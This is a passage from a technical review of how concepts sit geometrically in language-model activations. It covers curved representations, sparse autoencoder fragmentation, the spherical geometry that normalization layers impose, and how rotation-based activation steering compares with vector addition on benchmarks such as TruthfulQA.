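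Sarfati and colleagues also tried to predict the activations for every combination of mean and spread by adding the separate effects of each, and this failed. They suggest that the two interact non-linearly. For a normal distribution, though, the part of the log-probability that depends on x is

(m/s²)x − (1/2s²)x²,

which is linear in m/s² and 1/s². Halving the spread quadruples the effect of a given change in the mean, so adding effects measured separately for m and s should fail even if the representation is perfectly linear in these other two quantities. The choice of quantity matters here as it did for the Othello probes.

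An independent reproduction found the same curves, the same widening along the straight path and the same nearly constant spread along the spline. Summing the separate effects was again inaccurate, with the largest errors far from the reference point. However, the interpolated probes resembled the trained ones much less than Sarfati and colleagues had reported, even with their published code. The drop in the number of dimensions that the probes span at the last layer disappeared with a different optimizer, so the shape of a fitted field of probes depends partly on the training algorithm.

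### Dictionary directions that act locally

A sparse autoencoder has one dictionary of fixed directions for the whole space, as in the global view, but the basic design is also a collection of flat pieces. The coefficient of each active direction is a linear function of h, so the reconstruction is linear as long as the same directions stay active. Each active set has its own linear map, so there can be many more pieces than dictionary entries.

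Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways a dictionary can represent a curve. In capture, a few directions span the subspace that contains the curve and stay active all along it. Two directions can do this for a circle. In shattering, each direction is active on its own short stretch of the curve. In dilution, many directions are active on overlapping stretches, and no small group of them represents the whole curve. In tests on artificial mixtures of circles, spheres and other shapes, the number of directions allowed to be active at once largely determined which of these occurred. Capture was best when about four were allowed, and larger numbers led to dilution.

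They then trained autoencoders of five designs on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. To test for capture, they added dictionary directions one at a time and measured how much of a curve's variance the group explained. The explained variance kept rising well after the number of directions exceeded the number of dimensions the curve occupies, which indicates dilution. On the curve for calendar years, some directions were active for years with the same final digit, while others tracked the decade. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* gives the example of temperature, where a direction labelled as cold weather is active at one end of the curve and one labelled as extreme heat is active at the other.

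Each label is accurate for its own stretch but does not show that the two belong to one scale. Bhalla and colleagues suggest this is also why steering with single dictionary directions often works badly, since it pushes the activation off the curve, but they did not test that explanation directly.

Reassembling a curve requires finding the directions that belong together. Comparing the directions themselves does not work well, because those for opposite ends of a scale need not be similar. Bhalla and colleagues instead record only whether each direction is on (s_i = 1) or off (s_i = −1) and fit an Ising model, in which the probability of a pattern is proportional to

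exp(Σ J_ij s_i s_j + Σ h_i s_i).

The h_i account for how often each direction is active, so J_ij measures the direct tendency of two directions to be active together. A strongly negative J_ij can also indicate that two directions belong to the same curve, because directions for separate stretches of one curve exclude each other.

For colours, weekdays and temperature, this method grouped the directions correctly where grouping them by similarity failed, although the test used only three directions per concept. Applied to the whole dictionary, it also found groups for political bias and for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements, which are closer than dates and colours to the traits people want to monitor. Bhalla and colleagues nevertheless call the grouping a workaround, because directions with several roles make the pattern less clear.

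### How many pieces, and how much data

Ten flat pieces can follow a circle to within 5% of its radius. A surface with two independent cycles needs about 10 × 10 pieces, and one with four needs about 10,000. In general, the number of pieces grows like (1/ε)^(k/2) for a relative error ε on a surface of dimension k.

The errors that Shafran and colleagues report give a rough estimate of k, the dimension of the activation surface. If each activation is replaced by its nearest centroid, the mean squared error should fall in proportion to K^(−2/k) as the number of centroids K grows. On Gemma's layer 6, it fell from 1.53 to 1.10 when K rose from 1,000 to 32,000, which implies a k of about 21. The later layers of Gemma and Llama give 26 to 28. Noise would inflate these estimates. With k = 21, halving the error would take about 1,500 times as many centroids.

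Ten local directions removed only about 20 to 33% of the squared error that centroids alone left. With 32,000 regions, the mixture of factor analyzers (MFA) reconstructed activations better than sparse autoencoders at two of the four layers and worse at the other two. In Bhalla and colleagues' comparison on Llama, the MFA explained about 55% of the variance, while most of the autoencoders explained about 85%.

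Using more regions also leaves less data to fit each one. In Llama, where d is 4,096, a centroid and ten directions take about 45,000 numbers per region. With 100 million activations, 1,000 regions get 100,000 activations each on average, but 32,000 regions get only about 3,100 each, and rare regions get fewer than that.

Much of the need for so many regions comes from contexts that combine several concepts. Suppose each activation is the sum of a point on a weekday curve, a point on a month curve and a vector for one of ten languages. Covering every combination would take 7 × 12 × 10 = 840 centroids, whereas a method that could add vectors would need only 7 + 12 + 10 = 29. Bhalla and colleagues prove that a version of this problem arises for dictionaries whose entries are points. When several concepts are always present together, the points cover the combined surface and lie far from the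 surface for any one concept. An MFA can avoid some of this by using its local directions to represent variation in the other concepts, but ten directions can capture only a limited amount of that variation.

*Block-sparse featurizers* keep the additive structure of a sparse autoencoder but switch whole subspaces on and off. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) describes the activation as a sum of a few blocks z_gD_g, where the rows of D_g span the subspace for concept g and the vector z_g gives a position in it. The method keeps only the blocks with the largest |z_g|, so a whole colour circle can switch on as one unit. In theory, this should reduce the fragmentation that Bhalla and colleagues found. The method also gives each concept the same subspace everywhere in activation space, which is close to Olah's definition of a linear representation.

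### Joining neighbouring pieces

The columns of W_k can rotate freely, so a direction in one region has no automatic counterpart in the next. *A Gauge Theory of Superposition* (2026) addresses this by fitting principal components in each cluster, then comparing the two sets of coordinates for activations where neighbouring clusters overlap. *Atlas-based Manifold Representations for Interpretable Riemannian Machine Learning* (2025) describes a general method that fits a tangent plane to each piece of the manifold and adds a quadratic term for curvature. On a circle, the quadratic term reduces the number of pieces needed for a 5% error from ten to four. The method also builds maps between neighbouring pieces, but allows the maps to be slightly inconsistent because real data may not fit together exactly.

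Along a single curve, the pieces are easy to join, because the tangent has only two directions and "later" in one piece continues as "later" in the next. On a curved surface of two or more dimensions, joining each piece correctly to its neighbors may still not give a consistent direction. For example, suppose an arrow at the North Pole points along the Greenwich meridian. If it moves down to the equator, a quarter of the way around the equator to the east, and back to the pole, without ever turning relative to the ground, it returns pointing along the meridian at 90 degrees east. A direction for "more formal" carried from region to region in the same way could also depend on the route.

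## The case that normalization places activations on a sphere

On the third view, the transformer's architecture places activations on a curved surface, whatever concept they represent. Each layer rescales an activation to a standard length before processing it, and vectors of equal length lie on a sphere. *Traveling Words* (Molina, 2023) describes each token as a particle that travels over this sphere, layer by layer, until it reaches the region of the next word. If this is right, adding a concept direction affects the model mainly by rotating the activation, and the angle of rotation depends on the activation's original length.

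### From an activation to a point on a sphere

Let ‖h‖ be the length of the activation h, and let ĥ = h/‖h‖ be the vector of length 1 that points the same way. The root mean square of h is ‖h‖/√d, so

RMSNorm(h) = γ ⊙ h/(‖h‖/√d) = γ ⊙ √d ĥ.

The gain γ is a list of d learned numbers, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. Before applying the gain, RMSNorm projects h onto a sphere of radius √d, which is 64 if d is 4,096. Doubling h leaves the output unchanged.

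Older models such as GPT-2 use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean:

LayerNorm(h) = γ ⊙ (h − m**1**)/s + β.

Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the coordinates of h, **1** is the vector of all ones, and β is a learned shift. In *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024) explain that LayerNorm removes the part of h along **1** and rescales the rest to length √d. Before the gain and shift, the outputs therefore lie on a sphere of radius √d within the zero-mean hyperplane, the flat space of vectors whose coordinates sum to zero. When they ran a million tokens of Wikipedia through seven models, the activations had, on average, almost no component along **1** to remove. This was also true of the two Llama models, which use RMSNorm, so in practice the two methods do nearly the same thing.

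Unequal gains stretch the sphere into an ellipsoid. For RMSNorm, *Sphere Retraction Normalizations* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2026) gives the semi-axis lengths as √d|γᵢ|, so the shape stays a sphere only if all gains have the same absolute value. They usually do at the start of training, when every gain is 1. In trained models, *LayerRoPE* (2026) finds that the gains change in size and direction from layer to layer, partly because of a few outlier coordinates.

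The gain is not a serious problem for the sphere view, because it is linear and the layer's next matrix can absorb it. We can then describe each layer as applying a different matrix to points on the same sphere. *Analysis of mean-field models arising from self-attention dynamics in transformer architectures* (Burger, Kabri and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of substitution to extend results from the sphere to ellipsoids.

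### The Jacobian of RMSNorm

To find the Jacobian, we add a small change δ to h. The length of h grows by about ĥ·δ, so the new direction is

(h + δ)/(‖h‖ + ĥ·δ) ≈ ĥ + (1/‖h‖)(δ − (ĥ·δ)ĥ).

Multiplying by √d and the gain gives

J = diag(γ)(√d/‖h‖)(I − ĥĥᵀ),

where diag(γ) is the matrix with the gains on its diagonal. The matrix ĥĥᵀ picks out the part of δ that points along h, and I − ĥĥᵀ subtracts it. A small change along the activation itself therefore disappears, and only the part tangent to the sphere gets through, multiplied by √d/‖h‖. *A Geometric Analysis of Sign-Magnitude Asymmetry in a ReLU + RMSNorm Block* (2026) calls RMSNorm a radial filter for this reason. As *Chaos in reason* (2026) points out, LayerNorm has the same structure once the mean has gone.

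The error of this approximation, as a fraction of the sphere's radius, is of the order of (‖δ‖/‖h‖)². The largest step for which the approximation is accurate is therefore proportional to the activation's length, so a step that is small enough for a long activation may be too large for a short one.

Normalization makes even a perfectly linear reading depend on h. Suppose a layer reads a concept from the normalized activation with a fixed probe w of length 1. Leaving out the gain, the score is √d w·ĥ, and its gradient with respect to h is

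(√d/‖h‖)(w − (w·ĥ)ĥ).

This is w without its component along h, scaled by √d/‖h‖. To see how much its direction varies, take two perpendicular activations that both have a cosine similarity of c with w. Their gradients have a cosine similarity of

(1 − 2c²)/(1 − c²),

which is 0.99 for c = 0.1 and 0.90 for c = 0.3. It drops below 0.2 only when c exceeds about 0.67, which means that both activations already point strongly towards the concept. A single normalization mostly changes the size of the gradient and hardly turns it. The similarities below 0.2 in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* therefore probably come mostly from other parts of the network, such as attention weights that differ between contexts.

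### How far an added vector turns an activation

If the steering vector v is perpendicular to h, then h and αv form the short sides of a right triangle, and the activation turns by

arctan(α‖v‖/‖h‖).

This is the formula for the tangent step on the weekday circle, with ‖h‖ in place of R. The last three columns below give values for the normalized activation as fractions of its length, √d.

| Length added, relative to ‖h‖ | Angle turned | Component along h | Component along v | Jacobian's estimate of the component along v |
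|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6° | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.32 | 18° | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 45° | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 72° | 0.32 | 0.95 | 3.00 |
| 10 | 84° | 0.10 | 1.00 | 10.00 |

The Jacobian's estimate is 5% too high when the added vector is about a third as long as h, and 41% too high when the two are equally long. Increasing the added vector from three to ten times the length of h turns the activation only 13 degrees further but cuts what remains of the original activation by two-thirds.

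If v is not perpendicular to h, the rotation also depends on the angle between them. Adding a v as long as h turns h by half that angle, which is 30 degrees if they start 60 degrees apart and 60 degrees if they start 120 degrees apart. *Angular Steering* (2025) notes that addition can never turn an activation by a full 180 degrees.

The same coefficient therefore has different effects on activations of different lengths. If αv has length 20, it turns a perpendicular activation of length 20 by 45 degrees, but one of length 100 by only about 11 degrees. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) make this criticism of ordinary steering in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, and find that activation lengths vary much more in Gemma than in Llama or Qwen. On the sphere view, a direction can be the same everywhere while the right amount to add differs from token to token.

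### Why normalization gives angles a meaning

Normalization also helps answer Yao and colleagues' point that researchers must choose how to measure angles in activation space. Without normalization, a model's matrices could compensate for any stretching of that space. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* proves that, with RMSNorm, a layer's matrices can compensate only for rotations and reflections, with or without uniform scaling.

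A two-dimensional example shows why. RMSNorm without a gain sends (1, 0) to (1.41, 0), (0, 1) to (0, 1.41) and (1, 1) to itself. If we stretch the first axis tenfold, the first two activations become (10, 0) and (0, 1), which normalize to the same points as before. A matrix that compensates for the stretch must leave both points unchanged, so it must be the identity. But the third activation becomes (10, 1), which RMSNorm sends to (1.41, 0.14) instead of (1, 1), and the identity cannot correct that.

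This is the best argument for treating activations as points on a sphere, because it means the angle between two activations is a property of the model rather than of the coordinates we choose. It does not show that equal angles correspond to equal differences in meaning.

### The residual stream is not on the sphere

The main objection is that only the copy of h that each layer reads lies on the sphere, whereas people usually steer the residual stream itself. Everett (2026), in *Transforming Rank*, contrasts two arrangements. The original transformer normalized the stream after every addition, which is called post-norm:

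h_new = Norm(h + f(h)).

Here f is the computation that a block of the network performs. Most current models use pre-norm, which normalizes only the block's input:

h_new = h + f(Norm(h)).

*Forward Pass Domain Adaptation (Without Cross-Layer Backpropagation)* (2026) describes how OLMo-2 and Gemma 3 also normalize some of what they add to the residual stream. This limits the size of each addition but not the length of the total.

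In a pre-norm model, a change that the next block cannot detect may still affect the result. Suppose the stream is (10, 0) and the next block adds (0, 10), giving a vector at 45 degrees to the original. If we first double the stream to (20, 0), the block reads exactly the same normalized input and again adds (0, 10), but the sum is now (20, 10), at only 27 degrees. The Jacobian of the whole block shows the same thing. It is

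I + J_f J_Norm,

where J_f is the Jacobian of f and J_Norm that of the normalization. A change along h disappears in the second term but passes intact through the identity matrix I. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes the length of the stream as nearly free in the forward computation. That is true of what the next block computes, but less so over many blocks.

Karagodin, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Normalization in Attention Dynamics*, derive the general rule by treating depth as continuous time. If the layers add to h at a rate a, its direction changes at the rate

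(1/‖h‖)(a − (a·ĥ)ĥ).

A small addition of a given size turns a longer activation less. Adding a perpendicular steering vector three times as long as the original activation h makes the activation about 3.2 times as long, so small additions then turn it about a third as far. Strong steering therefore changes the activation's direction and makes the new direction harder for later layers to change. How far those layers turn it also depends on what they add, which steering changes too.

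The stream also gets longer without steering. Everett finds that, before training, each block adds a vector of roughly fixed length that is nearly perpendicular to the stream. If the stream starts with length 1 and each added vector has length 1, the first block turns the stream by 45 degrees, the 25th by 11 and the 100th by 6. The stream also grows in trained models, by about 4.5% per layer in GPT-2 XL according to *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, a post on the Alignment Forum. The same steering vector therefore turns an activation less in a late layer than in an early one.

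Some experimental models keep the residual stream on a sphere. Zhang and colleagues compared two ways to do this. Both first remove the part of a layer's output that points along the current activation h, leaving a remainder v. One method adds v to h and rescales the sum, which turns h by arctan(‖v‖/‖h‖). The other, GeoNorm, moves h along a geodesic and turns it by ‖v‖/‖h‖ radians. Both angles are about 5.7 degrees when ‖v‖ is 0.1‖h‖, but they are 72 and 172 degrees when ‖v‖ is 3‖h‖. In language models with about 770 million parameters, adding and rescaling gave a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 16.98 on educational web text, against 19.27 for GeoNorm. Following the surface therefore worked worse even on an exact sphere, perhaps because adding and rescaling limits each layer's turn to less than 90 degrees.

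### Activations of nearly equal length

The residual stream may lie close to a sphere even before normalization. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) argues that the activations it studies have nearly equal lengths and so form a thin shell. Aparin and Gaintseva's results for Gemma suggest that this isn't true of every model. A thin shell is also weak evidence of curvature, because vectors with many dimensions tend to have similar lengths. Vectors whose 4,096 coordinates are drawn independently from one normal distribution centred at zero vary in length by only about 1%, even without being projected onto a sphere.

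In some models, a few very large coordinates, known as massive activations, make up much of an activation's length and stay roughly constant across inputs. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* notes that they therefore contribute little to the variation between activations. They also limit how much the sphere's curvature can matter. If a constant vector accounts for 90% of the squared length and the rest is perpendicular to it, every activation lies about 18 degrees from that vector, so all of them fit on a small cap of the sphere. A plane tangent to the sphere at the cap's centre is only about 5% of the radius outside the sphere at the cap's edge, so global directions could work well there.

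### Concepts within the sphere

Normalization places activations on a sphere, but it does not determine the curves that concepts trace on that sphere. A straight line that does not pass through the origin becomes an arc of a great circle after normalization, because the line and the origin lie in one plane. Such an arc is a geodesic, so a concept stored along a line stays as straight as the sphere allows. Weekdays and character counts trace curves that bend more than the sphere requires.

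The two kinds of curvature can differ a lot in size. Suppose the weekday circle has a radius of 0.2‖h‖ and lies in a plane perpendicular to the rest of the activation. A tangent step of 0.2‖h‖ takes the activation 0.02‖h‖ outside the large sphere but 0.08‖h‖ outside the weekday circle. Rescaling the activation to its original length removes the first error but almost none of the second, so an activation can be exactly on the sphere and still be unlike any the model produces on natural text.

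Normalization might still make concepts more likely to form circles. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* cites an argument by Menary and colleagues that all concepts share one normalization factor, so if the component for one concept gets longer, ‖h‖ grows and normalization shrinks the components for all the others. There is no such interference if each concept's component has a constant length, which places its values on a sphere in its own subspace. However, the interference is slight for a small component. If a component accounts for 1% of the squared length of h, doubling it makes h only 1.5% longer. A constant length also would not determine the order or spacing of the days around the circle, which Karkada and colleagues derive from word statistics.

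## Steering by rotating activations instead of adding a vector

Adding αv to an activation changes both its direction and its length. Normalization keeps only the direction, so some researchers picture activations on a sphere and prefer to steer by rotating an activation while keeping its length fixed. The methods differ mainly in which plane they rotate in and how they choose the angle.

### A reflection and a predicted angle

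Pham and Nguyen (2024), in *Householder Pseudo-Rotation*, started this line of work after finding that activations within a layer have roughly the same length in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral. They train a probe w to separate activations on true answers from activations on false ones. The probe has no constant term, so its boundary, where w·h = 0, passes through the origin. If w has length 1, the mirror image of h in this boundary is

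h′ = h − 2(w·h)w,

which has the same length as h and lies on the other side. Mathematicians call this a Householder reflection. A small neural network then predicts the angle φ through which h should turn, having learned from the angles between matching false and true activations. If ω is the angle between h and h′, the steered activation is

[sin φ h′ + sin(ω − φ) h] / sin ω.

Pham and Nguyen edit only activations that the probe classifies as false, and only in the five layers where the probe is most accurate.

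They tested the method on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Its MC1 score is the percentage of questions on which the model gives the correct answer a higher probability than any false one. MC1 rose from 29.6 to 51.8 in Llama 2 7B and from 36.4 to 52.3 in Llama 3 8B. Inference-Time Intervention, which adds a fixed vector, reached 33.7 in Llama 2 7B. In Mistral 7B, the rotation method raised MC1 by less than one point, well within the standard error.

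Using the reflection alone, without the predicted angle, eliminated the gains. This makes sense geometrically, since an activation with a cosine similarity of −0.1 to w lies 5.7 degrees behind the boundary, and reflection turns it by only 11.5 degrees.

Since h′ is h plus a multiple of w, the rotation takes place in the plane of h and w. For any rotation that stops short of w, adding the right multiple of w and then restoring the length gives the same activation. The method differs from ordinary steering mostly in giving each activation its own angle, often zero. We can therefore learn little about rotation itself from the comparison with Inference-Time Intervention, or from the small rise in perplexity on Wikipedia text, from 13.71 to 13.72 in Llama 2. The network learns to predict an angle of zero for true activations, so it may have made few large edits on that text.

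### Rotation in a fixed plane

*Angular Steering* uses one plane for all activations and all layers. Its first axis, b₁, is a difference of means of length 1, taken from the layer whose difference vector is most similar to those of the other layers. The second axis, b₂, is the leading principal component of the difference vectors from all layers, without its part along b₁. If

p = (b₁·h)b₁ + (b₂·h)b₂

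is the part of h that lies in the plane, rotating p to the angle θ gives

h − p + ‖p‖(cos θ b₁ + sin θ b₂).

The part of h outside the plane stays the same. An adaptive version rotates an activation only if b₁·h is positive.

One experiment fitted a plane for sadness and happiness and another for anger and calmness, then steered a model by rotating its activations within each plane in steps of 10 degrees. A separate model trained to recognize emotions scored the text. The happiness score was low at 0 degrees, rose gradually until 140, fell between 290 and 310 and stayed low up to 350. The anger score was high up to 50 degrees, declined between 60 and 120, stayed low until 180 and then rose again. When asked how it was feeling, the steered model gave a numb reply at 0 degrees in the first plane, a contented one at 100 and a joyful one at 230.

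A single global direction for happiness would also produce a smooth rise and fall around the circle, so this pattern is not evidence that emotions lie on a circle. As θ goes around the circle, the activation's component along any fixed direction in the plane is ‖p‖cos(θ − θ₀), where θ₀ is the angle of that direction. This component rises and falls once per turn.

The paper tested general capability on six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using six benchmarks of 100 questions each. With the adaptive version, accuracy mostly stayed near its unsteered level all the way around the circle. The clearest exception was Qwen2.5-3B, which did worse on every benchmark between 160 and 280 degrees. Without the adaptive rule, both 3-billion-parameter models often produced incoherent text, while the larger ones stayed coherent. These runs used a plane for a different behaviour, so they don't measure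 how steering emotions affects general capability.

The method's side effects may be small partly because its edits are small. If p is 20% as long as h, rotating p by 180 degrees turns h by only 23 degrees, and no rotation in the plane can raise h's cosine similarity to b₁ above 0.2. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* that a fixed plane can prevent the method from reaching a required cosine similarity.

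*Angular Steering* also compares its fixed plane with the plane of h and b₁. In Qwen2.5-7B, the worst perplexity around the circle was 2.7 in the fixed plane and 33.5 in the plane of h and b₁. In the latter plane, p is the whole activation, so at 0 degrees every activation becomes a multiple of b₁ and loses everything specific to its context. The comparison is therefore partly between a weak intervention and a very strong one. The paper acknowledges that its choice of plane is a heuristic.

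### Moving along a great circle

You, Deng and Chen (2026), in *Spherical Steering*, rotate the whole activation towards a target. The target μ is the difference of means between true and false answers, scaled to length 1. If θ is the angle between h and μ, moving a fraction t of the way along the great circle between them gives

h ← ‖h‖ [sin((1 − t)θ) ĥ + sin(tθ) μ] / sin θ.

Suppose h is perpendicular to μ. Then t = 0.5 rotates h by 45 degrees, the same angle as adding a vector along μ that is as long as h. Setting t = 0.8 corresponds to adding a vector about three times as long. At t = 1 the activation becomes ‖h‖μ, so only its length still depends on the context. Adding a finite vector along μ cannot rotate h this far.

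A gate sets t separately for each token. It first computes

δ = −tanh(κ μ·ĥ),

which runs from −1 for activations that point towards μ to 1 for those that point away from it. If δ is below a threshold β, then t = 0. Otherwise

t = α(δ − β)/(1 − β),

where α is the maximum strength. You and colleagues suggest a κ of about 20, which makes the gate almost a switch. With β = 0.3, it opens when the angle to μ passes 90.9 degrees, and at 95.7 degrees t has already reached 95% of α.

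This can reverse the order of activations. With α = 0.6, an activation at 90.5 degrees stays where it is, while one at 95.7 degrees ends up at 41 degrees, much closer to the truthful direction than the first. The gate depends on little more than which side of a flat boundary an activation is on, as do Pham and Nguyen's probe and the adaptive rule in *Angular Steering*. Unlike another spherical method, it does not check whether the input is familiar.

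The table gives results on TruthfulQA for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For open-ended answers, the overall score is the percentage that one model classified as true multiplied by the percentage that another classified as informative.

| Method | MC1 | True | Informative | Open-ended score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 34.15 | 82.32 | 58.60 | 48.24 |
| Contrastive Activation Addition | 35.99 | 84.63 | 58.67 | 49.66 |
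| Inference-Time Intervention | 37.70 | 89.66 | 44.96 | 40.31 |
| Spherical Steering | 49.95 | 82.05 | 66.57 | 54.63 |

Rotation raised MC1 by almost 16 points, and addition raised it by less than 2. But open-ended answers improved only because they became more informative. The share of true answers fell slightly, which is odd for a vector meant to represent truthfulness. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, rotation raised MC1 from 35.9 to 48.7, while addition raised it to 40.2. Rotation also raised the open-ended score from 74.4 to 77.8, while addition lowered it to 68.0. Putting five example answers in the prompt gave a score of 76.9.

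The gains also varied a lot between benchmarks. In Llama, accuracy at choosing the right ending for a short story rose from 74.7% to 89.1%, but on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it rose only from 60.6% to 62.1%.

### How much is due to the gate

You et al. compared rotation with and without the gate in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Rotation beat the methods that add a vector even without the gate, so the gate does not explain the whole advantage. The gate mattered more when steering was strong. Without it, the open-ended score dropped sharply once α exceeded 0.6, whereas with it the score was stable up to α = 1. The gate affected multiple-choice accuracy less.

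They also switched the gate off in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to compare rotation with addition at different strengths. To match the two, they measured how much each reduced the effective rank of the activations, which is roughly the number of dimensions over which they spread. At the same loss of about 50, rotation's multiple-choice accuracy was 8 to 10 points higher. (The appendix gives β = 0.999 for these runs. By the formula this would almost always turn steering off, so it is probably a misprint for −0.999.)

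Even with the gate, steering can raise the MC1 score while making open-ended answers worse. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, with β = −0.05, raising α from 0.5 to 1 increased MC1 from 33.9 to 46.2 but lowered the open-ended score from 54.3 to 11.4, far below the unsteered model's 36.2. At α = 1, the judge rated 97% of answers true but only 12% informative.

The scoring of multiple-choice answers may favour gated methods. To score an answer, the evaluator feeds its text to the model and adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens. A gate that detects false answers will open more often while the model processes one. If the edit disrupts the model, the false answer becomes less probable, which raises MC1 without making the model more truthful. Pham and Nguyen's probe could have the same effect. The success of ungated rotation suggests that this is not the full explanation. The most direct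 check would be to add a vector through the same gate, but none of the baselines does this.

The number of steered layers also mattered. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, rotating in three layers instead of one raised the open-ended score from 52.2 to 74.4, while MC1 rose by less than two points. That increase in the open-ended score is larger than the difference between addition and rotation in the main results.

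An independent test found no advantage for rotation. In *Steering Geometry*, Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) steered models towards 20 human values, such as achievement, tradition and concern for nature, and measured how often the models chose the answer that fitted the value over a neutral one. In Qwen3.5-9B, Contrastive Activation Addition raised this rate by 11.7 points and Spherical Steering by 9.4. In Llama 3.1-8B, both methods raised it by 17.6 points. The researchers tuned each method separately and held out only about 20 examples per value for testing, so the difference in Qwen may be noise. But rotation's large lead on TruthfulQA does not extend to every task.

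### Separating angle from length

These comparisons change several things at once, including the layers, the gate and the way of choosing a strength. Aparin and Gaintseva used the same direction throughout and varied only the angle and the length. Let s be a concept direction of length 1 and c the cosine similarity between h and s. Then

h = ‖h‖(cs + √(1 − c²) u),

where u is a vector of length 1, perpendicular to s, that represents everything else in the activation. Rotating h until its cosine similarity to s is γ gives

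‖h‖(γs + √(1 − γ²) u).

Addition can reach the same direction. Adding as leaves the part along u alone, so the cosine equals γ when

a = ‖h‖(γ√(1 − c²)/√(1 − γ²) − c).

The result is √(1 − c²)/√(1 − γ²) times as long as h. Rescaling it to the length of h gives exactly the rotated activation. For a given activation and angle, rotation and addition therefore differ only in the length of the activation they produce.

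Aparin and Gaintseva tested seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The concepts were truthfulness, toxicity and, in two datasets, positive sentiment. They steered every token at a layer three-quarters of the way through each model. They used one random seed and two splits of the data, so small differences may not be reliable.

The first experiment tested whether an activation's length carries information about the concept. Probes trained on activations scaled to length 1 had accuracy within a percentage point of probes trained on the raw activations. For sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, accuracy was 92.4% with scaled activations and 92.5% with raw ones. Probes trained on length alone were correct 45 to 58% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.

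In most of these models, the first comparison is a weak test because activation lengths at the last prompt token typically varied by only 6 to 9%, and dividing by a nearly constant number changes little. Gemma is a better test because its lengths varied by 53% on average, and by 17 to 88% depending on the type of text. Normalization still lowered its probes' scores by less than a point. Such variation doesn't prevent rotation, which preserves each activation's own length, but it weakens Pham and Nguyen's argument that steering should preserve length because all activations in a layer have roughly the same length.

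### When a longer vector works better

Aparin and Gaintseva then rotated activations to a fixed cosine γ and multiplied the result by 0.9, 1, 1.1 or 1.2. The table compares results at the original length and at a length 20% greater. Perplexity is relative to the unsteered model, and the task gain is in percentage points. The angle and the length after addition assume an activation that starts perpendicular to the concept direction.

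| Target cosine γ | Angle turned | Length after matched addition | Perplexity, original length | Perplexity, 20% longer | Task gain, original length | Task gain, 20% longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6° | 1.01 | 1.10 | 1.12 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | 17° | 1.05 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.5 | 30° | 1.15 | 7.98 | 6.21 | 6.7 | 7.3 |
| 0.7 | 44° | 1.40 | 151.8 | 83.5 | 3.5 | 4.8 |

The evidence against preserving length comes mostly from steering strengths that already damage the text badly. At γ = 0.7, the longer vector reduced perplexity by a factor of 1.8, from 151.8 to 83.5 times its normal level, but the model is useless at either level. The reduction of about a fifth at γ = 0.5 is more relevant. At γ = 0.3, where steering had already achieved most of its effect on the task, the length made almost no difference.

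Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that an activation's length limits how much information it can hold, so a strong concept leaves less room for the context. Another possible explanation is that, in a pre-norm model, later layers change a longer activation's direction less. Those layers receive an unusual input after a strong edit, so limiting their influence may help. Matched addition would also limit it, and it kept perplexity lower than rotation did at high strengths.

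How far each token's activation is turned also matters. Aparin and Gaintseva compared two steering methods that preserve an activation's length. One adds a fixed vector and then rescales the result, and the other turns every activation by the same angle. With the average cosine matched, the fixed angle led to much higher perplexity at high strengths. One possible reason is that the first token's activation is disproportionately long in Llama and Qwen. If it is 20 times as long as the others, an addition that turns the others by 45 degrees turns it by only about 3, whereas the fixed-angle method turns them all equally. If later tokens rely on the first token's activation, addition may do less harm because it barely changes that activation. In the same comparison, rescaling after the addition made little difference.

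### The shortest path and its side effects

The great circle is the shortest route to a given cosine, but the shortest route need not disturb other concepts least. Nguyen and colleagues measure the side effects of replacing h with x, both of length 1, by the average squared change along other feature directions f:

E[(f·(x − h))²] = (x − h)ᵀΣ(x − h), where Σ = E[ffᵀ].

The goal is to find the x with the smallest side effects among those with the required cosine to the target. If the other features are spread evenly in all directions, Σ is a multiple of the identity matrix, so the side effects depend only on the distance from h to x, which makes the great circle optimal. Otherwise, a different x can be better.

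Suppose the target is truthfulness and a direction for formality has a cosine of 0.6 with it, while h is perpendicular to both. Rotating h along the great circle to a truthfulness cosine of 0.6 also raises its formality cosine from 0 to 0.36. Another activation of the same length has the same truthfulness cosine and a formality cosine of 0, but its cosine with the original h is 0.66 instead of 0.80. The better choice depends on how much each change affects the model. Nguyen and colleagues estimate these effects from natural activations. They use E[hhᵀ] in place of Σ, which penalizes changes along directions where activations are usually large.

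Aparin and Gaintseva tested the great circle by moving activations off it while keeping their length and their cosine to the concept direction the same. Moving them sideways by 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees, raised perplexity by 22 to 23%. The increase was 15 to 21% for random directions and 32 to 43% for directions along which activations vary a lot. The great circle was therefore better than the alternatives they tried, but they did not search for the best path. The differences between directions suggest that rotating by the same angle can disrupt the model more in some directions than in others, as Nguyen and colleagues assume.

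### Still one direction for the whole space

The probe results show that activations encode these concepts in their direction, not their length. Because the probes compare only two values of each concept, the results cannot show whether a concept follows a curve.

Rotating an activation h towards μ initially moves it in the direction μ − (μ·ĥ)ĥ. This direction varies with h only because the rotation follows a sphere. The method uses the same target μ for every activation, a single difference of means, as in ordinary steering. Rotation therefore corrects for the curvature that normalization creates, but not for any curvature in the concept itself.

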